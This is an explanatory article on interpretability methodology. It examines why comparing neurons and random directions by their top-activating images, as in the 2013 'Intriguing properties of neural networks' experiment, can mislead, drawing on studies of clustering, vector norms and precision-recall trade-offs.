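# Weaknesses of comparing neurons and random directions by their top-activating images

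## What did the 2013 experiment compare, and what did it claim?

Top-activating images are the pictures in a dataset that produce the strongest response in some part of an image-recognition neural network. Researchers collect them to find out what that part detects. If these pictures all show dogs, for example, researchers would guess that it detects dogs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used such pictures to compare a network's individual neurons with random mixtures of neurons, and reported that the two looked equally meaningful. The comparison takes up one short section of the paper, which also introduced adversarial examples, images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network misclassify them.

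If the conclusion is right, researchers have no better reason to study individual neurons than any other directions in the same layer. Whether top-activating images can support that conclusion depends a good deal on what the experiment compared.

### Units, directions and top images

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each unit outputs a number called its activation. (In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position of the image, "unit" here means one channel, the responses of one filter.) For a given image, the activations of a layer with n units are the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional space called the activation space.

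A direction in that space is a vector v with n entries. An image's score along v is the inner product, which is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching entry of v. The vector eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, so the score along eᵢ is the activation of unit i. The vectors e₁ to eₙ make up the natural basis. A random direction has entries drawn at random, so its score combines the activations of many units.

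Here is an invented layer with two units and four images:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score along v = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy | 5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| White dog | 4 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Green apple | 1 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Road | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

The daisy is the top image for unit 1, the apple for unit 2 and the dog for v. A second direction, w = (−0.8, 0.6), is at right angles to v. The dog scores 5.6 along v and −0.8 along w, and those two scores are enough to recover the original activations, 4 and 4. Replacing all the units of a layer with an equal number of perpendicular random directions is a random rotation, which loses no information.

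By 2013, it was already common to interpret units by looking at their top-activating images. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) gives a typical procedure. It computed a unit's activations on about 10 million held-out image regions, ranked the regions by activation, removed those that overlapped a stronger one, and displayed the top of the list. The paper says this lets the unit "speak for itself". Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this practice assumes the units form a distinguished basis that is especially good for extracting meaning. They set out to test that assumption by also finding the top-activating images for random directions.

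### Why units might differ from random directions

Since a rotation loses no information, any reason to favour the units has to come from what the network does with them. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) starts with an example where no such reason exists, a two-layer linear network that computes f(x) = W₂W₁x. If a matrix O rotates the first layer's output, the second layer can undo the rotation, since W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x. A single unit in the first layer could therefore stand for anything without changing the network's output.

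Real networks put a nonlinearity between the layers and apply it to each unit separately. One common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If an image gives the two units above the values 3 and −1, ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. If the network instead applied ReLU along v and w, the scores of 1 and −3 would become 1 and 0, which is the point (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. The result therefore depends on which axes the nonlinearity acts along. An appendix to *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) illustrates the two-unit case. ReLU moves every point with a positive first coordinate and a negative second one onto the first unit's axis, and every point in the opposite quadrant onto the second unit's axis.

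*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when the architecture makes it special in this way. The activation function "breaks the symmetry" between directions and may make the network more likely to align its features, the properties of the input that it represents, with single units. The paper gives neurons in convolutional networks as an example of a privileged basis, and word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model, as an example of a basis that is not privileged.

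In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) asked for which invertible linear maps A there is an invertible linear map B such that σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x, where σ is the nonlinearity. With no nonlinearity, every invertible A qualifies. For ReLU, A can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that older networks often used, A can only reorder the units. A rotation that mixes units, rather than only reordering them, fails in both cases.

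Brown and colleagues took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They rotated one layer at random just before its nonlinearity, froze it, retrained all the later layers, and then repeated this layer by layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained, although the first few layers tolerated rotation better. This shows that the network's computation depends on the basis, but it does not show that each unit means something to a person. They also found that networks trained from different random starting points do not end up with the same basis.

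*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) gives more direct evidence on where activations lie. Bird designed activation functions that act along directions other than the unit axes and trained small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) with them. He then swept a narrow cone through different directions and counted the activation vectors inside it. After training, the vectors clustered around the directions in which the activation function acted, even when these were not the unit axes. If this carries over to larger image classifiers, units are special only because designers apply nonlinearities to them.

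However, Elhage and colleagues argue that a network may need to represent more features than it has units, in which case the features cannot each have their own unit. Many units end up polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. A privileged basis is therefore a reason to expect some difference between units and random directions, but not a difference of any particular size. All of this work came after 2013, but the networks that Szegedy and colleagues studied already had nonlinearities of this kind.

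### The experiment

Write φ(x) for the activations of a layer when the input is image x, and I for a set of held-out images, that is, images the network did not see in training. For a unit, Szegedy and colleagues looked for images x′ that satisfy

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, with x ranging over I,

or come close to the maximum. The angle brackets denote the inner product and "arg max" means the image at which it is largest. For a random direction they replaced eᵢ with v:

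x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩, with x ranging over I.

The rest of the procedure was the same for units and random directions. The researchers then put the top images for each unit or direction in a row and wrote a caption saying what the images had in common.

They did this for two networks. The first was trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the MNIST test set as I. The second was AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on the photographs of ImageNet, with the ImageNet validation set as I. For each network, they showed four rows for units and four for random directions. The sixteen captions are listed below, slightly shortened.

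| Images | Single units | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | lower round stroke | upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke |
| MNIST | upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke | lower left loop |
| MNIST | left, upper round stroke | round top stroke |
| MNIST | diagonal straight stroke | right, upper round stroke |
| ImageNet | white flowers | white, spread flowers |
| ImageNet | postures | white dogs |
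| ImageNet | round, spiky flowers | spread shapes |
| ImageNet | round green or yellow objects | dogs with brown heads |

With the headings covered, it would be hard to tell which column is which, and that is the paper's point. But the captions are also quite loose. Three of the sixteen contain an "or", and two of those three are for units. A row of images needs much less in common to fit "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" than to fit either description alone. "Postures" and "spread shapes" would cover a great many photographs. The experiment doesn't show how many rows of arbitrary images would also have fit a caption of this kind.

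### The claim, in two strengths

Szegedy and colleagues' weaker claim is about a method. They write that the natural basis is "not better than a random basis" for inspecting a layer's activations. Taken narrowly, this means that someone who looks at top-activating images will find random directions as easy to describe as units.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also makes a stronger claim, about the network itself. According to the abstract, the result suggests that "the space, rather than the individual units" contains the semantic information in the high layers. The claim is weaker in the introduction, where the space contains "the bulk" of that information. The paper also argues that the finding calls into question the idea that networks disentangle the factors of variation in their data, for instance by representing colour in one unit and shape in another.

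The stronger claim follows from the weaker one only if top images would have revealed a difference between neurons and random directions, had there been one. If the method makes everything look meaningful, the weaker claim is still true but doesn't support the stronger one. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) later disputed the stronger claim with a rotation experiment that scored units and random directions against labelled concepts.

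Szegedy and colleagues draw a parallel with word vectors, which carry rich meaning in many directions. Word vectors are stable only up to a rotation of the space, so their individual coordinates are unlikely to mean much. But Elhage and colleagues give word embeddings as their example of a space without a privileged basis, so the parallel need not extend to a layer that applies a nonlinearity to each unit.

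The wording is also slightly inconsistent. In the text, "any random direction" gives rise to similarly interpretable properties, but in the formal statement the images are related "for many x′", with no indication of how many. The abstract refers to "various methods of unit analysis", but the section on units describes only one.

### What the section on units leaves out

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" does not name the layer used in the experiment, though it refers elsewhere to "high level units" and to the last feature layer. It calls the MNIST network convolutional, but lists only two kinds of MNIST network, a fully connected one and one built on an autoencoder.

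The paper also doesn't say how v was drawn, which could affect the result. In the two-unit example, v = (0.6, 0.8) has two positive entries and favours the dog, which activates both units. If the second entry is negative instead, giving (0.6, −0.8), the top image is the daisy, the same as for unit 1. If the sampling method gave mostly positive entries, it would tend to pick images that activate the whole layer. If it often gave a single dominant entry, many of the directions would be close to single units.

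The more serious gaps concern how the images were selected and judged. The section does not report how many units and directions the researchers examined or how they chose the rows they printed. Four good rows would be fairly impressive if they had examined only four, but not if they had examined several hundred. The researchers clearly knew that this matters, since the caption to their adversarial images states that the examples are "strictly randomly chosen" and that there was no postselection. The captions to the rows of top images include no such statement. This may be an oversight, and there is no sign that they picked the rows unfairly, but a reader cannot tell whether they did.

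The 2013 paper also reports no blind rating, in which people describe rows of images without knowing whether a unit or a random direction produced them, and no interpretability score, a number computed by a fixed rule. Without such a score, a moderate difference between units and directions would go unnoticed, because both would get captions. At a Carnegie Mellon University reading group in November 2014, Ryan Tibshirani raised the possibility of such a difference, suggesting that the images for units might be more "prototypical" than those for random directions.

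The speaker at that meeting, whose slides appear as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, asked how much meaning people would read into a random collection of images of the same size. People are very good at finding something that links random objects. In an earlier psychology experiment by Zhu, Rogers and Gibson, random lists of words had prompted descriptions such as "related to motel service". The most basic omission in "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" is that it reports no control using rows of images drawn without regard to activation, which would have been needed to answer the speaker's question.

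They acknowledge one limit, writing that their analysis gives insight into how φ behaves on a particular subset of the inputs but "does not explain the behavior on the rest of its domain". That subset is the few images at the very top of each ranking. They use the remark to introduce the adversarial examples, but it applies just as much to the rows of flowers and dogs, for both the units and the random directions.

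## Why would the top images for almost any direction look alike?

Top-activating images are selected because they lie at the extreme end of the same direction, so they are already alike in that respect. This is a selection effect, a regularity that comes from how a sample was chosen. In a trained network, it can make the images look coherent even if the direction stands for nothing in particular. Training places similar images near each other in activation space, so the images furthest along a direction tend to be neighbours, which tend to show the same kind of thing.

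Similarly, the ten towns furthest north-north-east in a country probably share a climate and an accent, but nobody would conclude that "north-north-east" means that accent.

### How images cluster in a trained layer

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, measured how strongly images of the same class cluster in ResNet152, a deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They passed 90,000 photographs from 300 classes through the network. For each photograph, they found the 30 nearest ones in a layer's activation space and calculated the share that belonged to the same class. The share expected by chance is about 0.003. The average was 0.10 at layer 142 and rose to 0.72 by layer 152, the last before the output. Other networks of the ResNet and VGG families showed the same late jump.

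The researchers also looked for density peaks, regions of the space where images crowd together. At layer 142, 97% of the images were in two large peaks, one mostly of animals and one mostly of man-made objects. Over the next few layers, these split into smaller groups and then into roughly one peak per class. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that, excluding some peaks, the most common class made up 89.9% of a peak on average at the output layer.

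For photographs, then, the selection effect should be strongest in the last few layers, and the 2013 experiment seems to have used such a layer. Handwritten digits need much less processing. In an appendix, Doimo and colleagues report that 78% of an MNIST image's nearest neighbours show the same digit when the images are compared by raw pixels. By the middle of the network, the share is close to 100%.

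### A worked example with ten digits

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement. Take ten digit classes with 1,000 images each, which is roughly the make-up of the MNIST test set. Each image's score along some direction is

score = class mean + individual noise.

The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the ten class means are also drawn from a normal distribution. Normal distributions are a reasonable first guess because a score along a random direction is the sum of many small contributions. Nothing in the model gives the direction a meaning, and chance determines which digit has the highest mean.

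Suppose the class means spread as widely as the noise, so their standard deviation is also 1. On average, the largest of the ten means is about 1.54 and the second largest is about 1.00. If each mean equals the average for its rank, about ten images in the whole dataset score above 3.96. An image from the class with the highest mean scores that high only if its noise exceeds 2.42, which has a probability of 0.0077, so about 7.7 of the top ten images come from that class. An image from the next class needs noise above 2.96, which is about a fifth as likely, so about 1.5 come from that class. Fewer than one comes from the other eight classes combined.

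The best class led by only about half a standard deviation, but the tail of a normal distribution falls so steeply that this lead is enough for the class to account for most of the highest activations. The table shows the same calculation for other spreads.

| Spread of class means (noise = 1) | Top ten from the best-placed class | From the second | From the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no clusters) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
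| 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

These figures are slightly idealized, because the gap between the two best classes varies from one direction to the next. Sometimes two classes almost tie and split the top ten. Allowing for this lowers the best class's average to about 7 images when the spread is 1, and to between 8 and 9 when it is 2. A random set of ten images would contain about one from any given class, and usually two or three from whichever class was most common in the set.

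The digit rows that Szegedy and colleagues printed for random directions look much like this. One is all twos, one is nearly all fives, and one is split between threes and twos, as we would expect from the model when two classes tie. The caption for the row of twos is "lower left loop", but ten twos share every stroke that twos usually have, so a caption naming any of those strokes would fit.

Class clusters explain two of the four rows for units less well, because each mixes three digits that share a stroke, such as fives, sixes and nines. These units may respond to strokes, or digits that share a stroke may lie close together in the layer, but there are too few rows to tell.

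The model also treats the differences within a class as pure noise, but thick twos and slanted twos probably form small clusters of their own, which would make real rows more coherent. The top images come from the class farthest along the direction and lie on the same side of that class, so they are likely to resemble each other more than ten random images from it would.

### Related classes

The simple model predicts much less similarity among the top images for the ImageNet validation set, which has 1,000 classes with only 50 images each. If the class means are independent and vary as much as the noise, the best-placed class supplies only about 2 of the top ten photographs. If they vary twice as much, it supplies 5 or 6. Many rows of photographs would therefore be mixed, unlike what the 2013 experiment found.

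However, the classes are not independent. Doimo and colleagues arranged the density peaks in the output layer into a tree, joining two peaks early if the region between them was also densely populated. Mammals were separate from other animals, dogs had their own branch, and similar breeds were closest together within it. A few layers earlier, one peak contained Samoyeds, keeshonds and chows, and another contained beach wagons, convertibles and minivans. A direction that gives one breed a high score will therefore usually give similar breeds high scores too.

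More than a hundred ImageNet classes are dog breeds, and ten photographs of six different breeds still look alike because they all show dogs. Viewers choose how general a description to use after seeing the images. They can write "Samoyeds" if every image shows one, or "white dogs" if the breeds are mixed. Szegedy and colleagues used the caption "white dogs" for a random direction.

Some directions are still more coherent than others. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* measured how similar a direction's top five images were, using a network trained on small photographs. The researchers grouped the activations into clusters and found that the top images for the directions of the cluster centres were more alike than those for single units. As they moved from one cluster centre towards a distant one, the similarity among the images closest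 to their current point dropped sharply. Both results fit the cluster account, under which a direction aimed at a cluster should have the most similar top images, and one that runs between two unrelated clusters should sometimes return a mixture.

### Long activation vectors

Some images also turn up at the top of many different rankings. The score of an image x along a direction v is

⟨φ(x), v⟩ = ‖φ(x)‖ ‖v‖ cos θ,

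where ‖φ(x)‖ is the length of the image's activation vector and θ is the angle between that vector and v. The length of v is the same for every image, so the ranking depends on the image's own length and its angle. In the two-unit layer described earlier, the white dog had the highest score along v = (0.6, 0.8), at 5.6. Now add an image with the same pattern of activations as the green apple but twice as strong, (2, 10). It scores 9.2 and takes first place, although the dog's vector points much more nearly along v.

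In a layer with many units, the cosine between an image's vector and a random direction is usually close to zero and roughly normally distributed. Suppose an image whose vector has ordinary length has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting into the top few, which requires a cosine about 3.7 standard deviations above zero. An image with a vector twice as long needs only half that cosine, so its chance is about 3 in 100. It will therefore appear among the top images for many otherwise unrelated random directions.

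*Understanding and Improving Proximity Graph based Maximum Inner Product Search* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect in searches of large databases for the items with the highest inner product with a query. Over 1,000 queries on each of four datasets, the longest 5% of vectors filled between 87.5% and 100% of the top-ten results. This was true even in a dataset of music ratings where a vector at the 95th percentile of length was only 1.16 times as long as the median one.

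The researchers calculated that an advantage of that size wins only 56% of comparisons between two items with positive scores. But to come first, a short item has to outscore every longer one, and a large dataset has many of them. When Liu and colleagues randomly removed items from one of the datasets, the share of long vectors in the results fell. Dataset size matters in the digit model for a similar reason. With 100 images per class instead of 1,000, the best-placed class supplies about 6.5 of the top ten images rather than 7.7.

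Liu and colleagues used vectors from search benchmarks, not the activations of an image classifier, so their percentages may not carry over. Still, there is some reason to expect long vectors in classifiers. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that the usual training loss pushes the network to assign a probability of 1 to the correct class, and that longer activation vectors produce more extreme probabilities. *Angular Visual Hardness* (2019) reports that the vectors keep growing during training. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) links a vector's length to the network's overall confidence. If that is right, the recurring images are often ones the network classifies confidently. These are probably clear, typical pictures, which are also the easiest to caption.

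Dividing each activation vector by its length before ranking would remove the effect. The formula Szegedy and colleagues used does not do this, and they do not report whether any image appeared in more than one row.

However, examples can recur without having unusually long vectors. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences instead of images, using the language model BERT. In one dataset of questions, they collected the top ten sentences for each of 768 neurons. The 7,680 places held only 4,551 different sentences, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared 56 times. The 1% of sentences that lay furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of the places. Nearly all the sentence vectors had about the same length, and normalising them left the top sentences mostly unchanged. These sentences seem to recur because they lie at the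 edge of the cloud of points.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also removed the most distant 1% of sentences, and then the most distant 10%. Coherent-looking patterns still appeared, so a few outliers cannot be the whole explanation. Their measurements of how close together the top sentences lie suggest that clusters are the main explanation.

### What equal pass rates can mean

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT may represent a concept. A global concept has a direction, and examples of the concept become more common as one moves along it from any starting point. A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it is meaningful only in the region where a particular dataset's sentences tend to lie. A local concept exists only as a cluster, with no direction along which it steadily increases. If such a cluster lies at the far end of a direction, the top images will look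 as coherent as they would for a global concept.

Nearly every direction then passes the 2013 test. Equal pass rates could mean that units and random directions are equally meaningful, or that units are much more meaningful but the difference doesn't show in the top images.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a meaningful direction passes the test, by producing a row of images with an obvious caption, 98% of the time. If random directions are meaningful, the probability that four out of four pass is 0.92. If they are meaningless, but clustering lets a meaningless direction pass 95% of the time, the probability is still 0.81, so four good rows would be very weak evidence that random directions are meaningful. If meaningless directions passed only 20% of the time, four good rows would be more than 500 times as likely if random directions were meaningful as if they were meaningless, which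 would be very strong evidence. Szegedy and colleagues had no estimate of how often meaningless directions pass, so it is hard to say how strong their evidence is.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that in BERT "a convincing description does not distinguish a model coordinate from a random direction". They apply the same reasoning to numerical scores. If a control with largely random directions scores almost as well as a trained system, a high score is weak evidence about what the system has learned.

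A measure finer than pass or fail could still detect a difference, but only against a fair baseline. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* added the activations of every pair of units in a layer and checked whether the top images of the sum were more alike than those of the better unit in the pair. For most pairs they were less alike, but this alone doesn't show that mixing units destroys meaning. If mixed directions and units were equally coherent on average and differed only by chance, the sum would still beat both units only a third of the time.

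### The best reply for the 2013 experiment

Szegedy and colleagues could reply that the coherence is itself a discovery, not a flaw in the measurement. If someone randomly reassigned the photographs to the same points, the top images would be a jumble in every direction. They are instead coherent in almost every direction, which shows that the layer arranges images by content. This is a good part of what it means for the space to carry semantic information.

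This reply seems right for photographs. Doimo and colleagues found that the raw pixels of ImageNet fall into two large groups, roughly light images and dark ones. The network discards that grouping and builds one based on animals, objects and eventually breeds. If the top images for a random direction are all dogs, that is therefore evidence of something the network has learned.

Similarity among the top images is weaker evidence of learning for digits, which already cluster well as raw pixels. Some kinds of coherence also don't require training. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* repeated its analysis on an untrained network and found that the directions of cluster centres already did better than single units. The untrained network's responses mostly followed colour, while the trained network's followed the class labels more closely. So the way the images in a row are similar is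 better evidence of learning than the fact that they are similar.

But the reply supports only the part of the 2013 claim about the space, not the part about the units. Rotating the space changes none of the distances, so the clusters stay the same. They would exist whether each unit detected one clear thing or no unit detected anything.

Suppose a layer has ten units and each responds only to its own digit, which makes the units very easy to interpret. An image's score along a random direction v is the activation of its digit's unit multiplied by v's entry for that unit. As long as the activations don't vary too much in strength, the top ten images will all show the digit whose unit has the largest entry in v. The top images for every random direction would then look as consistent as those for the units, even though only the units respond to a single digit.

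## What do the images below the top show?

In the ten-digit layer just described, the rankings for units and random directions differ only below the first ten images. The unit that responds only to sevens would rank every seven first, and all the other images would have an activation of zero. The ranking for a random direction that starts with sevens would soon mix in images of the digit with the second-largest entry in v, and then the third.

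### What a list of top images measures

Precision is the share of the images above some threshold that show a given concept. Recall is the share of the concept's images that lie above the threshold. A list of the top k images gives an estimate of precision at one very high threshold, the score of the kth image.

The list of ten top images gives almost no information about recall. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so even a perfect detector's list can contain at most a fifth of a class.

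The table uses the earlier model of ten digit classes to show roughly how quickly precision can fall as activation decreases along a single random direction. The class means in this case are spread as widely as the noise.

| Threshold | Images above it | From the best-placed class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.96 | 10 | 7.7 | 77% | 0.8% |
| 3.00 | 112 | 72 | 64% | 7% |
| 1.54 | 1,281 | 500 | 39% | 50% |
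| 0 | 5,000 | 938 | 19% | 94% |

If the best-placed class is twos, "twos" is a good caption for the first row but wrong for most images in the third row, even though that row contains half of all the twos.

### The unit that seemed to detect monarch butterflies

The best-documented case of this in a real image network comes from Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They studied units in AlexNet, the kind of network that Szegedy and colleagues had used for their photographs. They recorded the units' activations for 721,536 images that AlexNet classified correctly, and compared several measures of how selective a unit is for one class of object. Four of them can be computed directly from the activations:

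| Measure | Definition | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Every image of the class activates the unit more than any other image does | The whole range |
| Precision | Share of the most strongly activating images that belong to the class | The extreme top |
| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) | (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the mean activation for the class and μ₂ the mean for all other images | Two averages |
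| Maximum informedness | The largest value, over all thresholds, of the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate | The whole range |

Hit rate is another name for recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of images outside the class that lie above the threshold. Informedness is 1 if a threshold separates the class perfectly and 0 if the unit does no better than chance.

Gale and colleagues also considered how people interpret synthetic images designed to activate a unit strongly. They considered Network Dissection as well, which checks whether a unit responds in the parts of an image where a labelled object appears.

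The measures can disagree badly about the same unit. Judged by its top images, unit 1199 in fc6, a hidden layer near the output, looks like a monarch butterfly detector. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, a precision of 0.98.

However, the dataset contains 1,241 monarchs, so the 59 above the threshold are less than 5% of them. This is weak evidence against the unit being a monarch detector, because even a perfect detector would have only 60 monarchs among its top 60 images. Stronger evidence is that the unit's activation is zero for 72 of the monarchs, which is more than appear in its top 60. The dataset contains only images that AlexNet classified correctly, so the network can evidently recognise a monarch without this unit.

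Gale and colleagues then looked at the threshold with the maximum informedness, where the unit best separates monarchs from everything else. More than 99% of the images above this threshold do not show monarchs.

### Why rare classes make the last figure look worse

Monarchs make up about 0.17% of the dataset, so even a small false-alarm rate on the other 720,295 images can produce far more false alarms than there are monarchs. The table shows this for three invented detectors.

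| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Monarchs above threshold | Other images above threshold | Share that are not monarchs | Same share if monarchs were half the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 1,179 | 7,203 | 86% | 1% |
| 90% | 5% | 1,117 | 36,015 | 97% | 5% |
| 90% | 16% | 1,117 | 115,247 | 99% | 15% |

The first detector is very good by most standards, yet six out of every seven images above its threshold are false alarms. A figure of "over 99%" therefore means only that the false-alarm rate is more than about a sixth of the hit rate. The unit could still be useful for telling monarchs from other images.

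It could be much more than a sixth, and even a sixth counts against the caption. If the hit rate is 90%, for example, at least 110,000 photographs of other things activate the unit strongly enough to pass. They outnumber the monarchs about a hundred to one, but the only one that could appear in a row of ten top images is the single exception in the top 60.

The rarity of a class therefore distorts results in opposite ways at each end of the range. At the top, 59 monarchs out of 60 images is impressive partly because monarchs are so rare that chance would almost never produce that result. Lower down, the same rarity makes a moderately good separation look very poor. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate don't depend on how common the class is, so they are fairer for comparing units across classes.

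CCMAS does not depend on how common a class is either, but it can mislead for another reason. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for a tenth of all monarchs and 1% of other images, and zero for the rest. Its mean activation is 1 for monarchs and 0.1 for other images, so its CCMAS is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, which would suggest a highly selective unit. But the unit doesn't activate for nine monarchs out of ten, and only about 2% of the images that activate it show monarchs.

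*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports a related disagreement in networks trained to have more or less selective units. Precision and a class selectivity index of this kind mostly rose and fell together, but in one network the relationship became less consistent when training pushed strongly towards high selectivity. One explanation the paper offers is that a unit can maximise the index by being active for very few images, which does not maximise precision.

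### Does a unit have to detect an object?

Gale and colleagues also checked units in other networks that earlier work had called object detectors, including supposed bus detectors. These units again had low hit rates and high false-alarm rates. The researchers conclude that convolutional networks trained to classify images "do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers".

One reply is that a hidden unit may track something other than an object class. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested single units much as neuroscientists test single brain cells. Many units responded to a particular curvature in an object's boundary, wherever the shape was in the image. Their selectivity approached that of well-studied neurons in V4, an area in the middle of the primate visual system.

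A unit that responds to a curve would fail every test for an object class, because many different objects share that curve. If unit 1199 responds to, for example, black lines around patches of orange, then many of the photographs above the threshold may not be errors. Monarchs would rank at the top because they show the pattern most clearly, and a monarch photographed from an odd angle might not activate the unit.

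This reply is plausible, and it limits what we can conclude about the units from their hit rates and false-alarm rates. A unit with a bad score for "monarch" might have an excellent score for a description that nobody has tried. Even then, the top images would have led a viewer to the wrong description, "monarch butterflies", and only images lower in the ranking could have corrected it.

It also makes the captions from 2013 harder to interpret. "White flowers" for a unit and "white dogs" for a random direction may both describe the highest-activating images accurately but most of the activation range badly. Gale and colleagues examined units, not random directions, so their figures can't be used to determine which caption fits the full range better. To find out, someone would have to compute hit rates and false-alarm rates for both, using the same images and concepts.

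### What the middle of the range can reveal

The images in the middle can also contain information that the top images lack. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, show this by planting a bias in the training data. They trained a small convolutional network to classify white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. In about 60% of the training images, the shape's position indicated its class, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right.

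The six images with the highest output for "square" were all large squares, with no sign of a preference for the left. Of six images drawn at random from around the point where the output changes from positive to negative, three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left and two were squares elsewhere. The network's output seems to depend partly on position, which is not apparent from the top six.

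Six images are a very small sample. If a third of all images have the shape on the left, six random images would include at least four with it there about one time in ten. O'Mahony and colleagues have better evidence from the network's last hidden layer. When they sorted images by the shape's position, images with shapes in similar places had somewhat similar activations. A network trained without the bias did not show this pattern.

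The experiment was also easier than the usual case in two ways. The researchers studied an output unit, so they knew from the start that it stood for "square", whereas someone studying a hidden unit has to work out what it stands for. The researchers also knew which bias to look for. A viewer who didn't might have seen only a jumble of shapes and concluded that the middle of the range was noise.

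The information was still useful in practice. O'Mahony and colleagues used images from near the zero point to retrain networks on two standard test datasets, one of faces and one of birds, in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the correct label. They report that the retrained networks relied less on the cue. They also found that the middle of the range was a good place to look for mislabelled images.

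### Comparing the top with the whole range

None of these studies had the same judge assess both the top and the rest of the range under the same rules. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, did this for language models, using text excerpts instead of images. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate one layer of a model. It usually has many more units, called features, than the layer, but only a few are active at a time. Researchers often use features because they expect them to have clearer meanings than neurons.

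To measure how clear the meanings were, Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sort evaluation. Each trial works as follows:

1. Choose two neurons, or two transcoder features, A and B.
2. Show a judge ten excerpts that activate A and ten that activate B.
3. Show one more excerpt, which activates either A or B.
4. Ask the judge which of the two it belongs to.

Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged 500 trials for each setting. Guessing would be right half the time. The task is easy if A responds to one clear theme and B to another, but if each responds to a mixture, the ten excerpts may not include anything like the new one.

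Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the ten excerpts in two ways. In the first, they took the ten with the highest activations. In the second, they ranked all the stored excerpts for a neuron or feature by activation, divided the ranking into ten equal groups and drew one excerpt from each, so that the set covered the range of stored activations.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small language model from Google, the neurons scored about as well as the transcoder features when the judge saw the top excerpts, but noticeably worse when the excerpts came from the whole range. A researcher who looked only at top excerpts would have concluded that neurons and features were equally clear, which is the same kind of conclusion Szegedy and colleagues drew about units and random directions.

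One neuron in the same layer suggests a reason for the lower score. Shabalin and Piotrowski found separate clusters of words such as "red", "transparent", "display", "visible" and "redirect" among its 4,096 strongest activations. Ten excerpts from the top may come mostly from one or two of these clusters, whereas ten from across the range are likely to come from several.

The comparison may favor transcoder features because they fire less often than the neurons they resemble, typically about a third as often in this layer. Ten groups drawn from a feature's range may therefore stop at a level where a neuron's range continues into weaker and more varied activations. However, the researchers kept only each neuron's stronger activations, those among the largest in the layer for a given word or word fragment. The neurons' scores fell when the researchers kept more of the weaker activations, so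 the neurons might have scored even lower on the complete range.

The study also used no human raters, and a language model may notice different patterns than a person would. But at least in image networks, people are also less accurate at predicting a unit's response when the images are less extreme.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with learned features, not with random directions. Learned features may remain clear at lower activations because training selects for features that are active on few inputs. Random directions are not selected this way. The result shows that two kinds of direction can look alike in their top images and differ in the images below, but whether neurons and random directions differ below the top remains open.

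A second experiment in the same paper shows the opposite problem, a concept that affects a neuron's activations but not its top example. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the single neuron or feature that best distinguished texts containing the pair from texts containing only one of its words. They measured success as the probability that a text with the pair gets a higher score than a text without it, where 0.5 is chance. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best neurons averaged between 0.85 and 0.89, depending on the layer, and the best features averaged between 0.96 and 0.99.

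They then checked whether the top example for the chosen neuron or feature contained the word pair. It did in 75.6% of cases for the features and 0.0% for the neurons. The neurons' activations carried a good deal of information about the word pairs, but their top examples didn't show this.

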